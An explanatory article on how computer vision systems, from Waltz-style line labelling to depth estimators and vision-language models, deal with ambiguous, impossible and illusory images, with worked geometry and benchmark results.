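# How computer vision systems handle ambiguous and impossible images

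## Why one picture can have several readings or none

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information about the world from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, how far away they are, or what a drawing depicts. Most work in the field uses pictures that have one right answer, but a smaller body of work uses pictures that don't. An ambiguous image has two or more incompatible readings, like the well-known drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. Other pictures show objects that could not exist, make equal lines look unequal, or make a level pavement appear to have a pit in it. Psychologists have long used such pictures to study how people see, and computer scientists now use them to study machines. Understanding the results requires a fact of geometry that applies to every image, including ordinary photographs.

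### What projection throws away

A camera forms an image by letting each point of its sensor collect light from a single direction. The simplest way to arrange this is a pinhole. Put the pinhole at the origin, point the camera along the Z axis, and take a point in the scene at (X, Y, Z), so that Z is its depth. The ray from that point through the pinhole meets an image plane at distance f, the focal length. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, finds the meeting place from two similar triangles. The large one has height Y and base Z, the small one height y′ and base f. Their ratios are equal, so y′/f = Y/Z, and the same holds sideways:

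x′ = fX/Z,  y′ = fY/Z

Doubling an object's distance from the camera halves the size of its image. Straight lines stay straight in a photograph, but lengths and angles are not preserved, so nobody can determine a true length from one photograph without further information.

With a focal length of 50 mm, a man 1.8 m tall standing 6 m from the camera has an image 50 × 1.8/6 = 15 mm high. A doll 0.3 m tall standing 1 m away also has an image 50 × 0.3/1 = 15 mm high. If the doll is an exact one-sixth model of the man, their images match at every point, because dividing X, Y and Z by six leaves X/Z and Y/Z unchanged. (Blur might distinguish the doll from the man with a real lens, but not with a pinhole.) Film-makers use the same arithmetic when they place one actor much nearer the camera than another to make a wizard look much taller than a hobbit.

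The lens adds a second uncertainty. *Adapting Monocular Depth Estimation in Novel Scenes through Disparity Refinement* (2026) explains that multiplying the focal length and every depth by the same number λ leaves the image unchanged, since λf/λZ = f/Z. With a 100 mm lens, the man at 12 m is again 15 mm high in the image. The whole image stays the same only if every depth in the scene is multiplied by λ. When a photographer moves back and uses a longer lens, the distance between the sitter and the background does not change, so the background looks closer to the sitter.

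Going from a scene to its image is the forward problem, and it has one answer. Going back is the inverse problem, and it is ill-posed: no unique scene corresponds to the image. The only known remedy, according to *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception*, is to impose constraints on the scenes that may count as interpretations. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers hoped that physical constraints would leave exactly one candidate. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* describes how that hope gave way, around 1990, to ranking the remaining candidates by probability. Bayes' rule gives the form of the ranking:

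P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The last factor is the prior, the probability a system assigns to each scene before processing the image. The man and the doll produce the same image, so the middle factor is equal for both and only the prior affects the odds between them. If men at 6 m outnumber such dolls at 1 m by a thousand to one in a system's training data, the odds are a thousand to one for the man.

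If a picture contains nothing but bare wall, the camera could have been one metre from it or five, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Averages Hide*. They tested 11 recent models that estimate distance in metres from one photograph, using 4,406 pictures of everyday scenes. Some models were run both with and without the camera's details, which made 18 evaluations in all. A picture counted as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within about 25% of the true depth. The best evaluation, published in November 2026, failed on 7.7% of pictures. Across all 18, in 78.8% of failures the model had the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong. They also compared shots of an empty table with matching shots that had objects on it, and the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. This fits the idea that familiar things supply the missing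 scale, but objects also add texture and shape, and the comparison cannot separate these effects.

Some psychologists reject this framing. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, follows James Gibson, who held that natural surroundings contain patterns specific to whatever an animal successfully perceives. A walking observer gets optic flow, the changing pattern of the view, which reveals the direction of travel and the layout ahead. Even in a still view, an object's position against the horizon indicates its size, because gravity keeps most things on the ground. Warren anticipates the objection that "most things rest on the ground" is itself a prior. Whoever is right about animals in the wild, a single picture contains much less of the information Gibson described, because it removes the motion and its maker may have broken the usual regularities on purpose. Warren gives the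 example of an African fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which judges distance by the electric shadow that an object casts on its skin. The method works for most objects, but a perfect metal sphere 3 cm away matches a cube 4.5 cm away, so the fish misjudges the sphere's distance. Such spheres are rare in African rivers, whereas ambiguous pictures are common in laboratories because people draw them.

### Five kinds of picture

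Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, sorted illusions by their appearance into ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions. For testing a machine, it is more useful to sort pictures by what counts as a correct answer, since a score is meaningless until someone has decided that. Five kinds of picture cover most of the research.

**Bistable images** have two readings that people see one at a time. In the duck-rabbit, the usual example, the same two projections can be seen as a beak or a pair of ears. A full answer names both readings and makes clear that they compete, though either animal is correct if the question forces a choice. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) paired the duck-rabbit with a matched, unambiguous control image of a duck and a rabbit side by side. "A duck and a rabbit" describes the control accurately but is a poor description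 of the duck-rabbit, because it leaves out that the readings compete. None of the models tested, several of which were built on the open LLaVA design, identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when simply asked for a description.

**Impossible figures** look like solid objects, but no ordinary object of the kind they suggest could produce them. In the Penrose triangle, three straight bars seem to join at right angles into a closed loop. Illusions Index's *Impossible Triangle* locates the contradiction in the bottom bar, which would have to lie both in front of the topmost point and behind it. Each corner is acceptable alone, and the conflict appears only when all three must belong to one object. Line labelling, an early method of checking drawings, looks for this kind of conflict. However, Gregory built a wooden object in 1968 that looks like the triangle from one position only, and a sculpture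 13.5 m high in East Perth, Australia, does the same. A vision system should therefore reject the closed triangle and ideally add that separated bars could look like this from one spot. It would be wrong to say that the object in a photograph of the Perth sculpture cannot exist.

In a **visual illusion**, what people see differs systematically from what a ruler or a light meter shows, which is close to Gregory's own definition. The Müller-Lyer figure has two equal lines that look unequal, one with fins pointing outwards and one with fins pointing inwards. The fins are the inducer, the part that causes the false appearance. Gregory proposed that they resemble the corners of rooms and buildings in perspective, so the brain corrects for a depth that the page does not have. "Equal" and "unequal" can both be correct descriptions of the lines. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between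 the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) makes this point with two circles of the same size, one of which looks bigger. Neither answer is wrong unless the question specifies the actual or the apparent size.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) shows how much a model's answer depends on the question. It tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet in November 2026, each with and without a reasoning step. When asked for the physical fact, Haiku without reasoning gave the illusory answer 13% of the time, and the other three settings gave it 3% of the time or less. When asked how the figure looked, the models gave the illusory answer in 71% to 89% of cases, even when the prompt had already stated the true one. Those replies would be wrong if graded against physical measurements, but most would be right if graded against how the figure looks to people.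 The exceptions come from Haiku without reasoning, because the side it chose did not follow the inducers (the parts of the figure that cause the illusion), so its agreement with people may be only verbal.

**Pictures hidden at another scale** contain one image in their fine detail and another in their broad patches of light and dark. Aude Oliva and Philippe Schyns developed the best-known form, the hybrid image, in 1994. A famous example shows Albert Einstein from close up and Marilyn Monroe from across the room. Both faces are in the file, so naming either one is correct, but a complete answer names both and gives the distance at which each appears.

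**Flat pictures that look deep** include chalk drawings of chasms on pavements, murals in forced perspective and some large advertisements. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collected 468 photographs of them, about 40% on walkways. A correct response distinguishes the surface from the picture on it, for example by treating the pavement as flat and the drawing as showing a chasm. It also can't treat everything in the scene as flat, because about 40% of the scenes have real people or objects on or near the drawing.

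### Three kinds of system

The form of a system's output limits which of these answers it can give. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels and computes a score z for each. It usually converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main designs. A convolutional network applies small local filters in layers, building larger features out of smaller ones. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, which are small squares of pixels, and relates every patch to every other from the start. For the duck-rabbit, the fullest answer either design can give is 0.5 for duck and 0.5 for rabbit. A blurred photograph of one animal, or a sharp photograph of both, could produce the same two numbers. A classifier also cannot reject a scene unless its list has a label for that.

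A depth estimator returns one number for every pixel, the distance from the camera to whatever that pixel shows. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, which is in real units, from relative depth, which leaves the scale open. If a relative depth map D is valid, so is αD for any positive α, and in some versions αD + β. Relative depth therefore avoids having to choose between the man and the doll. Modern estimators learn cues such as shading, perspective and overlap from large collections of images, many of them with depths from laser scanners or other sensors. Because an estimator returns only one depth per pixel, it can't represent a second reading of a picture, and it returns a depth map even for a Penrose triangle.

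A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text, so it is the only one of the three that can name two readings, report that a scene is impossible, or distinguish what is measured from how it looks. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from pixels to words in its simplest form. A vision encoder E turns the image x into a list of vectors, V = E(x), one for each patch. A connector P converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words, T = P(V). The language model then receives T followed by the question, and processes the whole sequence as if it were text to produce an answer. The encoder has about 400 million parameters, the connector 50 million, and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained only the connector, whereas most developers now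 train the encoder and the language model together.

Connectors differ in how much image information they pass to the language model. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) describes two main designs: a resampler, which condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors (32 or 64 in two influential cases), and a projector, which keeps one vector for every patch. The model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, and also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The language model has no access to fine detail lost in the patches or the connector.

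A VLM's answers also depend on what its language model learned from text. Lee and colleagues found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images, and 42.3% without the pictures. Guessing would give 12.2%. Much of a VLM's success can therefore come from the wording of the question. This could easily happen with famous illusions, which textbooks and websites describe at length.

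### How human vision differs

People also rely on expectation, but they have more ways of checking it. They move their eyes to collect the information a task requires, as *Scene analysis in the natural environment* stresses. They also compare the views from their two eyes, and move their heads to see near things shift against far ones. Gregory notes that more nerve fibres run down from the cortex to the brain's relay station for vision than run up to it from the eyes. These checks can fail. The inside of a hollow mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards, even with both eyes open, until the viewer comes within a metre or so, and knowing about the illusion does not remove it. Yang and colleagues contrast human vision, which is rich in prior knowledge, with networks that mostly lack it. However, the scale errors of depth estimators suggest that networks have strong priors too, and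 that the larger difference is in how people and networks gather evidence. A VLM usually works from the one image file it receives, unless it has a tool for cropping and enlarging. The fair comparison is therefore with a person looking at the same photograph, who cannot walk around the chalk chasm either. Even that person has an advantage, because two eyes and a small head movement are enough to show that the print or screen is flat, and the file contains no such surface.

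### Robustness

In most of computer vision, robustness means that a model's answer stays the same when the image is damaged. Lee and colleagues ran a typical test on GLM-5.3, a related model with the same kind of connector. Moderate noise and moderate changes in brightness had no clear effect, but extreme noise cut accuracy by 21 points and a twelvefold increase in brightness cut it by 17. The right answer never changes during such a test, so the test only measures whether the model keeps giving it.

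Let A(x, q) be the set of acceptable answers to question q about image x. A system is robust here if its answer falls within A(x, q) and, after any change to the image or the question, its new answer falls within the new set. It must hold steady when the change is irrelevant, such as a different line thickness, and respond when someone removes the fins, separates the duck from the rabbit, or asks about length instead of appearance. Constancy alone is too weak a standard for the five kinds of picture, since a model that answers "the lines are equal" for every Müller-Lyer figure is constant but wrong as soon as someone lengthens one line by 10%. An adversarial example, an input that an opponent has altered to make a model answer wrongly, tests the same requirement.

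## Testing a line drawing for contradictions

The Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd drew the first impossible triangle in 1934. Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist, and his son Roger, a mathematician, independently devised the same figure and published it in 1958. *The six blinds and the elephant* (2023) quotes their explanation of what is wrong with it, "false connexions of the parts". A person can check for such connections by looking closely, and around 1970 computer scientists found a way for a program to do so. They wanted computers to recover solid shapes from line drawings, and a program that does this must be able to detect when no solid fits the drawing.

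### A catalogue of corners

David Huffman in the United States and Max Clowes in Britain published much the same method separately in 1971. They limited themselves to solids with flat faces and exactly three faces at every corner, seen from a viewpoint where no unrelated edges happen to line up. Every line in a drawing of such a solid shows one of three types of edge:

- At a convex edge (+), both faces are visible and the solid bulges towards the viewer, as at the near edge of a box.
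- At a concave edge (−), both faces are visible and form a valley, as where the side of a box meets the floor.
- At an occluding edge, only one of the two faces is visible, and whatever appears on the other side of the line is farther away. An arrow along the line records which side is in front.

Since the arrow can point either way, a line has four possible labels. If the labels were independent, two lines meeting at a point could have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and three lines could have 64. Solid geometry allows very few of them:

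| Junction | Appearance | Conceivable labellings | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | two lines | 16 | 6 |
| Arrow | three lines, one angle wider than 180° | 64 | 3 |
| Fork | three lines, every angle under 180° | 64 | 5 |
| T | three lines, two of them forming a straight bar | 64 | 4 |

Waltz (1972), in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*, explains how to derive the list of possible junctions. Three planes through a point cut the space around it into eight parts. At a corner of a solid, material fills some of those parts, and the viewer stands in one of the empty ones. Going through every filling and every viewpoint produces all the junctions that can occur. If material fills only one part, as at the corner of a cube, the corner appears as a fork when the viewer can see three faces, an arrow when two are visible, and an L when only one is. A T usually shows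 one edge passing behind another rather than a corner.

The middle line of an arrow is either convex or concave. If it is convex, the outer lines are both occluding or both concave. If it is concave, the outer lines are both convex. A fork has three convex lines, three concave lines, or one concave line and two occluding lines. An L always has at least one occluding line. In a T, the bar is occluding and the stem may have any of the four labels.

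Each line represents one edge, so it must have the same label at both ends. If no choice of allowed junctions achieves this for the whole drawing, the drawing is impossible, meaning that no solid of the permitted kind could produce it.

### Filtering a cube

An obvious way to run the test is to try combinations one after another. A drawing of a cube with three visible faces has a fork in the middle and three arrows alternating with three Ls around the outline. For these seven junctions, the catalogue allows 5 × 3³ × 6³ = 29,160 combinations. David Waltz, then a doctoral student at MIT, had a much larger catalogue, and he decided to shorten each junction's list of entries before searching. His filter compares neighbouring junctions and deletes any entry that gives their shared line a label that no entry at the other end can match. Each deletion may leave other entries without a match, so the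 program continues until nothing changes.

With the Huffman and Clowes catalogue, the filter works on the cube like this:

1. Each of the three inner lines is the middle line of an arrow, so it is either convex or concave. The fork loses its three entries with occluding lines and keeps two, all convex and all concave.
2. Each line of the outline joins an arrow to an L. Where an arrow's outer line is occluding, the cube is in front and the background behind. Three of the six L entries put the background in front, including both of those that contain a convex line, and the filter deletes them.
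3. No L has a convex line any more. The arrows therefore lose the entry with convex outer lines, which was also their only entry with a concave middle line.
4. The all-concave fork no longer has a match, so the fork must be three convex edges.

Each arrow now has two entries left, and each L has three. Only four complete labellings remain. In one, the whole outline is occluding and the cube floats in the air. In each of the other three, two neighbouring outline edges are concave because the cube stands on a floor or is attached to a wall on its left or right. Neither a program nor a person could tell from the drawing alone which of the four is true. If the program is also told that nothing touches the cube, only the floating-cube labelling remains.

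Waltz expected to need a full search after the filter, and wrote that he was "amazed" when the filter alone gave every line a unique label in his first few scenes. In more complicated scenes, only a few lines remained undecided, and Waltz himself could not tell what kind of edge some of them were. He considered it a strength that the program kept the alternative labels for such lines instead of picking the most probable one. The running time grew in proportion to the number of lines.

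Much of this success came from richer labels. Waltz first added shadows and the cracks between touching objects, which gave each line seven possible labels. An L then had 49 conceivable labellings but only 9 legal ones. Next he split the labels according to the lighting on each side of the line and whether the edge separated two objects, which produced more than fifty. Only seven of these could occur on the boundary between the scene and the table, compared with three of the earlier seven. A more detailed description adds many more conceivable combinations than legal ones, so each comparison between neighbours removes a larger share of the possibilities. With the finer labels, the filter gave the same result as a complete search in every case Waltz tried, whereas with the coarser labels it left entries that belonged to no complete labelling.

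*Impossible by Degrees* (Ghrist and Ghrist, 2026) describes a ring of gears, each meshing with the next, so that neighbours must turn in opposite directions. The ring can turn only if it has an even number of gears. Suppose a program applies Waltz's filter to a ring of five. Either direction at one gear is compatible with the opposite direction at both neighbours, so the filter deletes nothing, even though no solution exists. To find the contradiction, the program has to assume a direction for one gear and follow the consequences all the way round.

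Checking a single ring takes one trip around it. But drawings can have many interlocking loops, and a program may have to make assumptions, fail and go back many times. Lefteris Kirousis and Christos Papadimitriou proved in the 1980s that deciding whether a drawing of this kind has a consistent labelling is NP-complete. Every known method that handles all such drawings has a worst-case running time that grows extremely fast with the size of the drawing. Waltz's running times were short for the scenes he tried, but those results do not carry over to the hardest possible drawings.

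### A pyramid with legal labels

A drawing with no consistent labelling is impossible under the assumptions, but some impossible drawings can be labelled consistently. Huffman's example was a drawing of a three-sided pyramid with its top cut off, seen from above. Each corner of the top is a fork with three convex lines. Each corner of the base is an arrow, with a convex line in the middle and an occluding line on either side. All six junctions are in the catalogue, so the labelling is consistent.

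The three sloping faces lie in three planes that meet at one point, where the tip of the pyramid used to be. Each sloping edge lies in two of these planes, so all three edges pass through that point when extended. Projection keeps straight lines straight, so the three lines in the drawing must also meet at a point. Any two of them will, but the third may miss. Suppose the first two meet at (0, 0) on the paper, in millimetres, and the third should run from a base corner at (0, 60) to a top corner at (0, 20). If the pen slips and puts the top corner at (0.2, 20), the extended third line passes 0.3 mm to the side of the meeting point, and no flat-faced pyramid could produce that drawing. The labels can't reveal this error because they record the type of edge each line shows, not the line's position.

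People see nothing wrong with such a drawing, even when the error is much larger. Zenon Kulpa, who spent years classifying impossible figures, put the pyramid in a separate class. According to *The Eye Beguiled*, he used the name "probable" for objects that look right at first but turn out on inspection to be unrealisable. He also found, as Futility Closet's *Huffman's Pyramid* recounts, that the drawing makes sense if the far side of the solid hides a fourth sloping edge. It is then a correct picture of a four-sided object, and only the three-sided pyramid that people see is impossible.

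### Solving for depth

Kokichi Sugihara of the University of Tokyo found a test that uses positions as well as labels. Sugihara, in *Spatial Realization of Escher's Impossible World*, puts the eye at the origin and the picture at distance 1, so that a corner at (X, Y, Z) appears at x′ = X/Z, y′ = Y/Z. The drawing supplies x′ and y′. The depth Z is unknown, and it is convenient to work with t = 1/Z. Each face lies in a plane aX + bY + cZ + 1 = 0, where a, b and c are also unknown. If the corner lies on the face, its coordinates satisfy this equation, and dividing by Z gives

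ax′ + by′ + c + t = 0

Every unknown now appears only to the first power, multiplied by a number that can be measured on the paper. Each corner gives one such equation for each face it belongs to. Let **w** be the list of unknowns, with a t for each corner and an a, b and c for each face, and let A be the table of known multipliers. The equations are then A**w** = 0.

The labels also indicate which parts of the object are in front of others. For a given face and corner, the left-hand side above must be negative if the face hides the corner and positive if the corner is nearer than the face. With signs reversed where needed, these conditions become B**w** > 0, where B is another table of numbers from the drawing. Sugihara proved that a drawing represents a solid with flat faces if and only if A**w** = 0 and B**w** > 0 have a common solution. The full procedure in Sugihara's *Mathematics of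 Impossible Objects* uses the catalogue of junctions to find a possible interpretation, then applies this test to accept or reject it.

Because the theorem is exact, it is almost useless on real drawings. The truncated pyramid has 6 corners and, with the hidden base, 5 faces, so there are 6 + 3 × 5 = 21 unknowns. Its two triangular faces give 3 equations each and its three four-sided faces give 4 each, for a total of 18. If all 18 are independent, three unknowns can be chosen freely. Those three choices are just enough to place a single plane, so every solution puts all the faces in that plane. No face is then in front of another, so B**w** > 0 fails. A solid pyramid needs a fourth free choice, which exists only if one of the 18 equations follows from the other 17. This happens when the three sloping edges, if extended, meet exactly at one point. A computer stores coordinates to a limited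 number of digits, so the edges almost never meet exactly, and the test rejects nearly every drawing of a truncated pyramid.

Sugihara's remedy was to find the surplus equations in advance. He proved that a set of equations has no surplus if, for every group of two or more faces,

|V| + 3|F| ≥ |R| + 4

where |V| is the number of corners on those faces, |F| the number of faces and |R| the number of corner-and-face pairs. For the pyramid the left side is 21 and the right side is 22, so there is one equation too many. The program removes one, solves the rest together with the inequalities, and moves the misplaced corner to wherever the solution puts it. A drawing fails only if the reduced set has no solution either.

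The rule counts equations but does not measure how badly the drawing violates the one that was removed. The count is the same whether a top corner is 0.2 mm or 20 mm out of place. Someone still has to judge how large a correction is acceptable, although the theorem seemed to make such judgement unnecessary.

### The Penrose triangle as a loop

The Penrose triangle passes the labelling test. Its drawing has twelve junctions. Three arrows and three Ls lie on the outside, three Ts lie at the corners of the hole, and three more Ls lie just beyond the Ts, where one bar turns into the next. One consistent labelling marks the outside lines, the edges of the hole and their short extensions past its corners as occluding, and the remaining long line on each bar as convex. Each junction then matches a labelling in the catalogue. Kulpa notes in *Putting order in the impossible* that many impossible figures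 belong to the class Sugihara called labelable.

The Penrose triangle fails the exact equations for the same reason as the carelessly drawn pyramid. It has three visible L-shaped faces, and each pair shares one convex line. Three planes in general position meet at a single point, so the three convex lines should meet at a point when extended, but in the drawing they enclose a triangle. The figure has 9 corners, not counting the Ts, which are only places where one edge passes behind another. Six of the corners lie on two visible faces and three lie on one, which makes 15 pairs, so |V| + 3|F| is 18 and |R| + 4 is 19. For the three sloping sides of the pyramid, the numbers are 15 and 16. Each figure has one equation too many, so the counting rule does not distinguish a Penrose triangle from a badly drawn pyramid. They differ in how much correction they need, since the pyramid needs one corner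 moved very slightly and the triangle would have to change beyond recognition.

Roger Penrose, in *On the Cohomology of Impossible Figures*, found a way to measure the contradiction. He cuts the triangle into three overlapping pieces, one around each corner. Each piece is a correct picture of an ordinary bracket whose distance from the eye is the only unknown, as with the man and the doll. Where pieces 1 and 2 overlap, they show the same point on the same bar. Let d₁₂ be the distance of that point according to piece 1 divided by its distance according to piece 2, and define d₂₃ and d₃₁ in the same way. For a real object, the pieces can be moved closer or farther away until every ratio is 1.

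Suppose that along each bar the next corner is 1.1 times as far from the eye as the last, and begin with all three corners 1 m away. Each overlap then has a mismatch of 1.1:

d₁₂ × d₂₃ × d₃₁ = 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331

Moving piece 2 out to 1.1 m makes d₁₂ equal to 1 but raises d₂₃ to 1.21. Moving piece 3 out to 1.21 m then makes d₂₃ equal to 1 but raises d₃₁ to 1.331. The first corner would now have to be both 1 m and 1.331 m away. Any further move multiplies one ratio by some number and divides another by the same number, so the product of the three ratios stays at 1.331. Moving the pieces can shift the mismatch to another joint or spread it among the joints, but can remove it only if the product is 1.

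Penrose's title refers to cohomology, the branch of mathematics that deals with pieces that fit together locally but may not fit around a hole. He applied it to a second figure, a ring of seven staircases. Each staircase can be seen as going up or down, and neighbours must differ, as in the gear problem. The figure is impossible because seven is odd. Penrose notes that six or eight staircases would have been consistent.

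Ghrist and Ghrist turn this into a general rule for figures made of two-state parts. They label each link 0 if its ends must agree and 1 if they must differ. A consistent reading exists if and only if the labels around every loop add up to an even number. Their contrasting example is a connected field of Necker cubes, wire-frame drawings that can be seen facing either of two ways. Every link requires agreement, so every total is zero and the whole field has exactly two readings. The same calculation therefore identifies both impossible figures, which have no consistent reading, and bistable ones, which have two. Ghrist and Ghrist also describe an intermediate case, in which two cubes in the field are fixed to face opposite ways. No reading satisfies both constraints, but the contradiction comes from these added constraints and disappears when they are removed.

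### Solid objects that look impossible

The product around the loop also gives the size of the gap needed to build a physical model of the triangle. A builder can make the first two joints properly and leave the third open, with one loose end directly behind the other and 1.331 times as far from the eye. The gap is invisible from that one position. The calculation is even simpler for a drawing without perspective. If the bars are 10 cm long and run in three directions at right angles to one another, each at the same slant to the line of sight, every bar ends 5.8 cm deeper than it began, and the last one finishes 17.3 cm behind the starting point. Gregory's wooden triangle of 1968 uses such a gap. Kulpa (1983) points out in *Are Impossible Figures Possible?* that the Penroses' original article had already included a photograph of a model of the staircase. The Japanese artist Shigeo Fukuda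 used hidden gaps to build M. C. Escher's *Waterfall*.

Other builders join the ends of the figure and bend its parts. Mathieu Hamaekers made a Penrose triangle with curved surfaces that look flat from the right position. Sugihara (2005), in *A Characterization of a Class of Anomalous Solids*, observes that any figure of this kind could be built with curved surfaces, but that these surfaces seldom fool anyone because it is very hard to light them so that they look flat.

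Sugihara's equations have many solutions whenever they have one, but people notice only the solution with right angles, so his own trick is to build one of the others. He took a drawing of an endless staircase like the one in Escher's *Ascending and Descending*, removed the surplus equations, solved the rest and made a paper model from the answer. All the model's faces are flat, and parts that look connected are connected. The stairs can close into a loop because some of the steps are not level. The illusion survives small head movements better than the other tricks do, because there is no gap to come into view.

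Not every drawing offers this freedom. The number of free choices is the number of unknowns minus the number of independent equations, and it is at least four for any correct drawing of a solid. Sugihara compares two drawings in which a straight rod passes through windows in a pair of walls, in front of parts of the frames that it should pass behind. One drawing leaves exactly four free choices, which forces the vertical edge between the walls to be a ridge, and no straight rod fits. The other leaves six, so the builder can make that edge a valley, with the outer ends of the walls nearer to the viewer, and a straight rod fits. In another example, four columns stand on a block. The block alone has four free choices and each column adds one, making eight, which is enough for the columns to lean in different directions while appearing upright. A straight rod can then pass in front of the columns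 that look nearer and behind those that look farther away. Sugihara's guideline is that a strange-looking solid is almost impossible with only four free choices but may be possible with more. He calls this guideline vague because whether a solid looks strange depends on the people who see it.

Sugihara also took drawings of ordinary objects and built unusual solids that match them. One of these solids appears to have three slopes descending from right to left. A ball placed at the left end seems to climb them one after another, but it is actually rolling downhill. A program that interprets a photograph of this solid as three ordinary slopes will find no contradiction, even though it is wrong about the object's shape.

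A drawing is therefore "impossible" only under stated conditions. Sugihara's one-page summary lists five: the faces are flat, the viewpoint is not a special one, three faces meet at each corner, the drawing contains only visible edges, and it shows the whole object. A triangle with a hidden gap breaks the condition about viewpoint, and Hamaekers's triangle breaks the condition about flat faces. The endless staircase can have flat faces and real joints, but it violates the assumption that steps are level and corners square, which is not on the list. Penrose also excluded other readings, such as a picture of a picture, by referring to the "natural interpretation" of a drawing. A program can prove that no object satisfies its conditions, but it cannot prove from one image that there was no object in front of the camera.

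### From drawings to photographs

All of these methods start from a finished drawing in which every line is present and every junction has a known type. With a photograph, the lines must first be extracted, and a single mistake can change the result. If two visible faces of a cube are equally bright, for example, the edge between them is not visible in the image, and the fork in the middle becomes an L. Its two lines run to arrows, where they can only be labelled convex or concave, but every legal L needs an occluding line. The program therefore finds no consistent labelling and classifies an ordinary cube as impossible.

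Waltz knew about this problem and added entries to his catalogue for the most common missing lines and for some accidental alignments, such as a distant edge that seems to end at a nearer corner. If more than a few lines were missing, the program generally could not label the scene. He worried more about the opposite error, in which the program finds a consistent but false interpretation of faulty data, with no indication that anything is wrong. Each added entry lets the program label some damaged drawings of real objects, but it also makes the program more likely to accept an impossible figure.

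*Line Labeling and Junction Labeling* points out that the classical algorithms also depended critically on sorting the junctions correctly beforehand, although different types can look much alike in a real image. An arrow whose outer lines almost form a single straight line is only a few degrees away from a T. The bar of a T has to be occluding, whereas the outer lines of an arrow may also be convex or concave, so a small error in measuring an angle makes the program look up the wrong labels in the catalogue. The proposed solution was to estimate the types of lines and junctions together, as probabilities. Evidence from the rest of the image can then correct a doubtful junction, but a contradiction only makes a reading improbable and no longer proves that the drawing is impossible.

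Most photographs also show objects the catalogue was not designed to cover. Waltz thought cylinders and cones would be manageable. He hoped to handle furniture and tools by wrapping them in simplified flat-sided envelopes, but he believed this would first require a way to reconstruct an object's hidden parts. According to a University of Alberta lecture slide titled *Junctions are constrained*, the method's drawback is that nobody can get the lines and junctions from real images. Later systems learned to work directly from pixels, so they no longer needed a perfect drawing. But they also had no list of legal corners, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether they can still detect a contradiction.

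## What is lost between pixels and words

Line labelling can fail when a drawing is missing one line. A vision-language model (VLM) has no catalogue of junctions, but it too can judge a figure only from the details that reach its language model. For example, the Penrose triangle differs from an ordinary triangular frame mainly in where a few lines stop. Researchers have therefore tested whether VLMs can report simple facts about lines, circles and coloured squares in unambiguous images.

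*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. Its seven tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting the crossings of two lines, and naming the letter inside a red oval. Four leading models of the time averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. Larger images made little difference on most tasks, but moving the shapes farther apart brought several models close to 100%. Expectation also affected the answers. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more overlapping circles, 99.7% of its answers were "five", the number of rings in the Olympic logo.

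A wrong answer on such a task could come from poor vision, poor counting or a misleading memory. A mistake in copying a grid of colours has fewer possible causes.

### Copying a grid of colours

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, gave models an image 512 pixels square, divided into equal cells of solid colour, and a key such as white = 0, red = 1, blue = 2. The models had to write out the matching table of numbers. Exact match is the share of grids copied without error, and cell accuracy is the share of cells that are right. With three colours, guessing gives a cell accuracy of about 33%.

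The image is large enough for this task, so a lack of resolution does not explain a model's failure at this size. A vision encoder with 16-pixel patches cuts the 512-pixel-wide image into 32 patches each way, or 1,024 in all. Each cell of a 9 by 9 grid is 512/9 ≈ 57 pixels wide, or about three and a half patches, and always contains at least four whole patches of a single colour. The encoder in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers, more than the patch's original 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. After the connector's two-by-two merging, the language model receives 256 vectors, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, and has to extract 81 colours from them.

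The results, published in April 2026, give exact match first and cell accuracy second, in per cent:

| Grid | Cell width | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 171 px | 100 / 100 | – | 100 / 100 | – |
| 6 × 6 | 85 px | 97.3 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 9 × 9 | 57 px | 0 / 65.6 | 97.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 12 × 12 | 43 px | 0 / 41.5 | 94.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 |
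| 20 × 20 | 26 px | 0 / 33.7 | 0 / 64.4 | 0 / 87.8 | 47.3 / 84.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 px | 0 / 0 | 0 / 34.1 | 0 / 38.5 | 0 / 35.0 |

GPT-5-mini copied nearly every 6 by 6 grid perfectly but no 9 by 9 grids. The stronger models copied larger grids, but none copied a 32 by 32 grid. GPT-5-mini's cell accuracy of zero at that size is suspicious, because guessing would do better. The test limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the units of text a model writes) and gave zero to any answer the scoring program could not read. A 32 by 32 table contains 1,024 digits and nearly as many commas, so the limit may have cut answers short. A 20 by 20 table fits well within the limit, so the failures at that size need another explanation.

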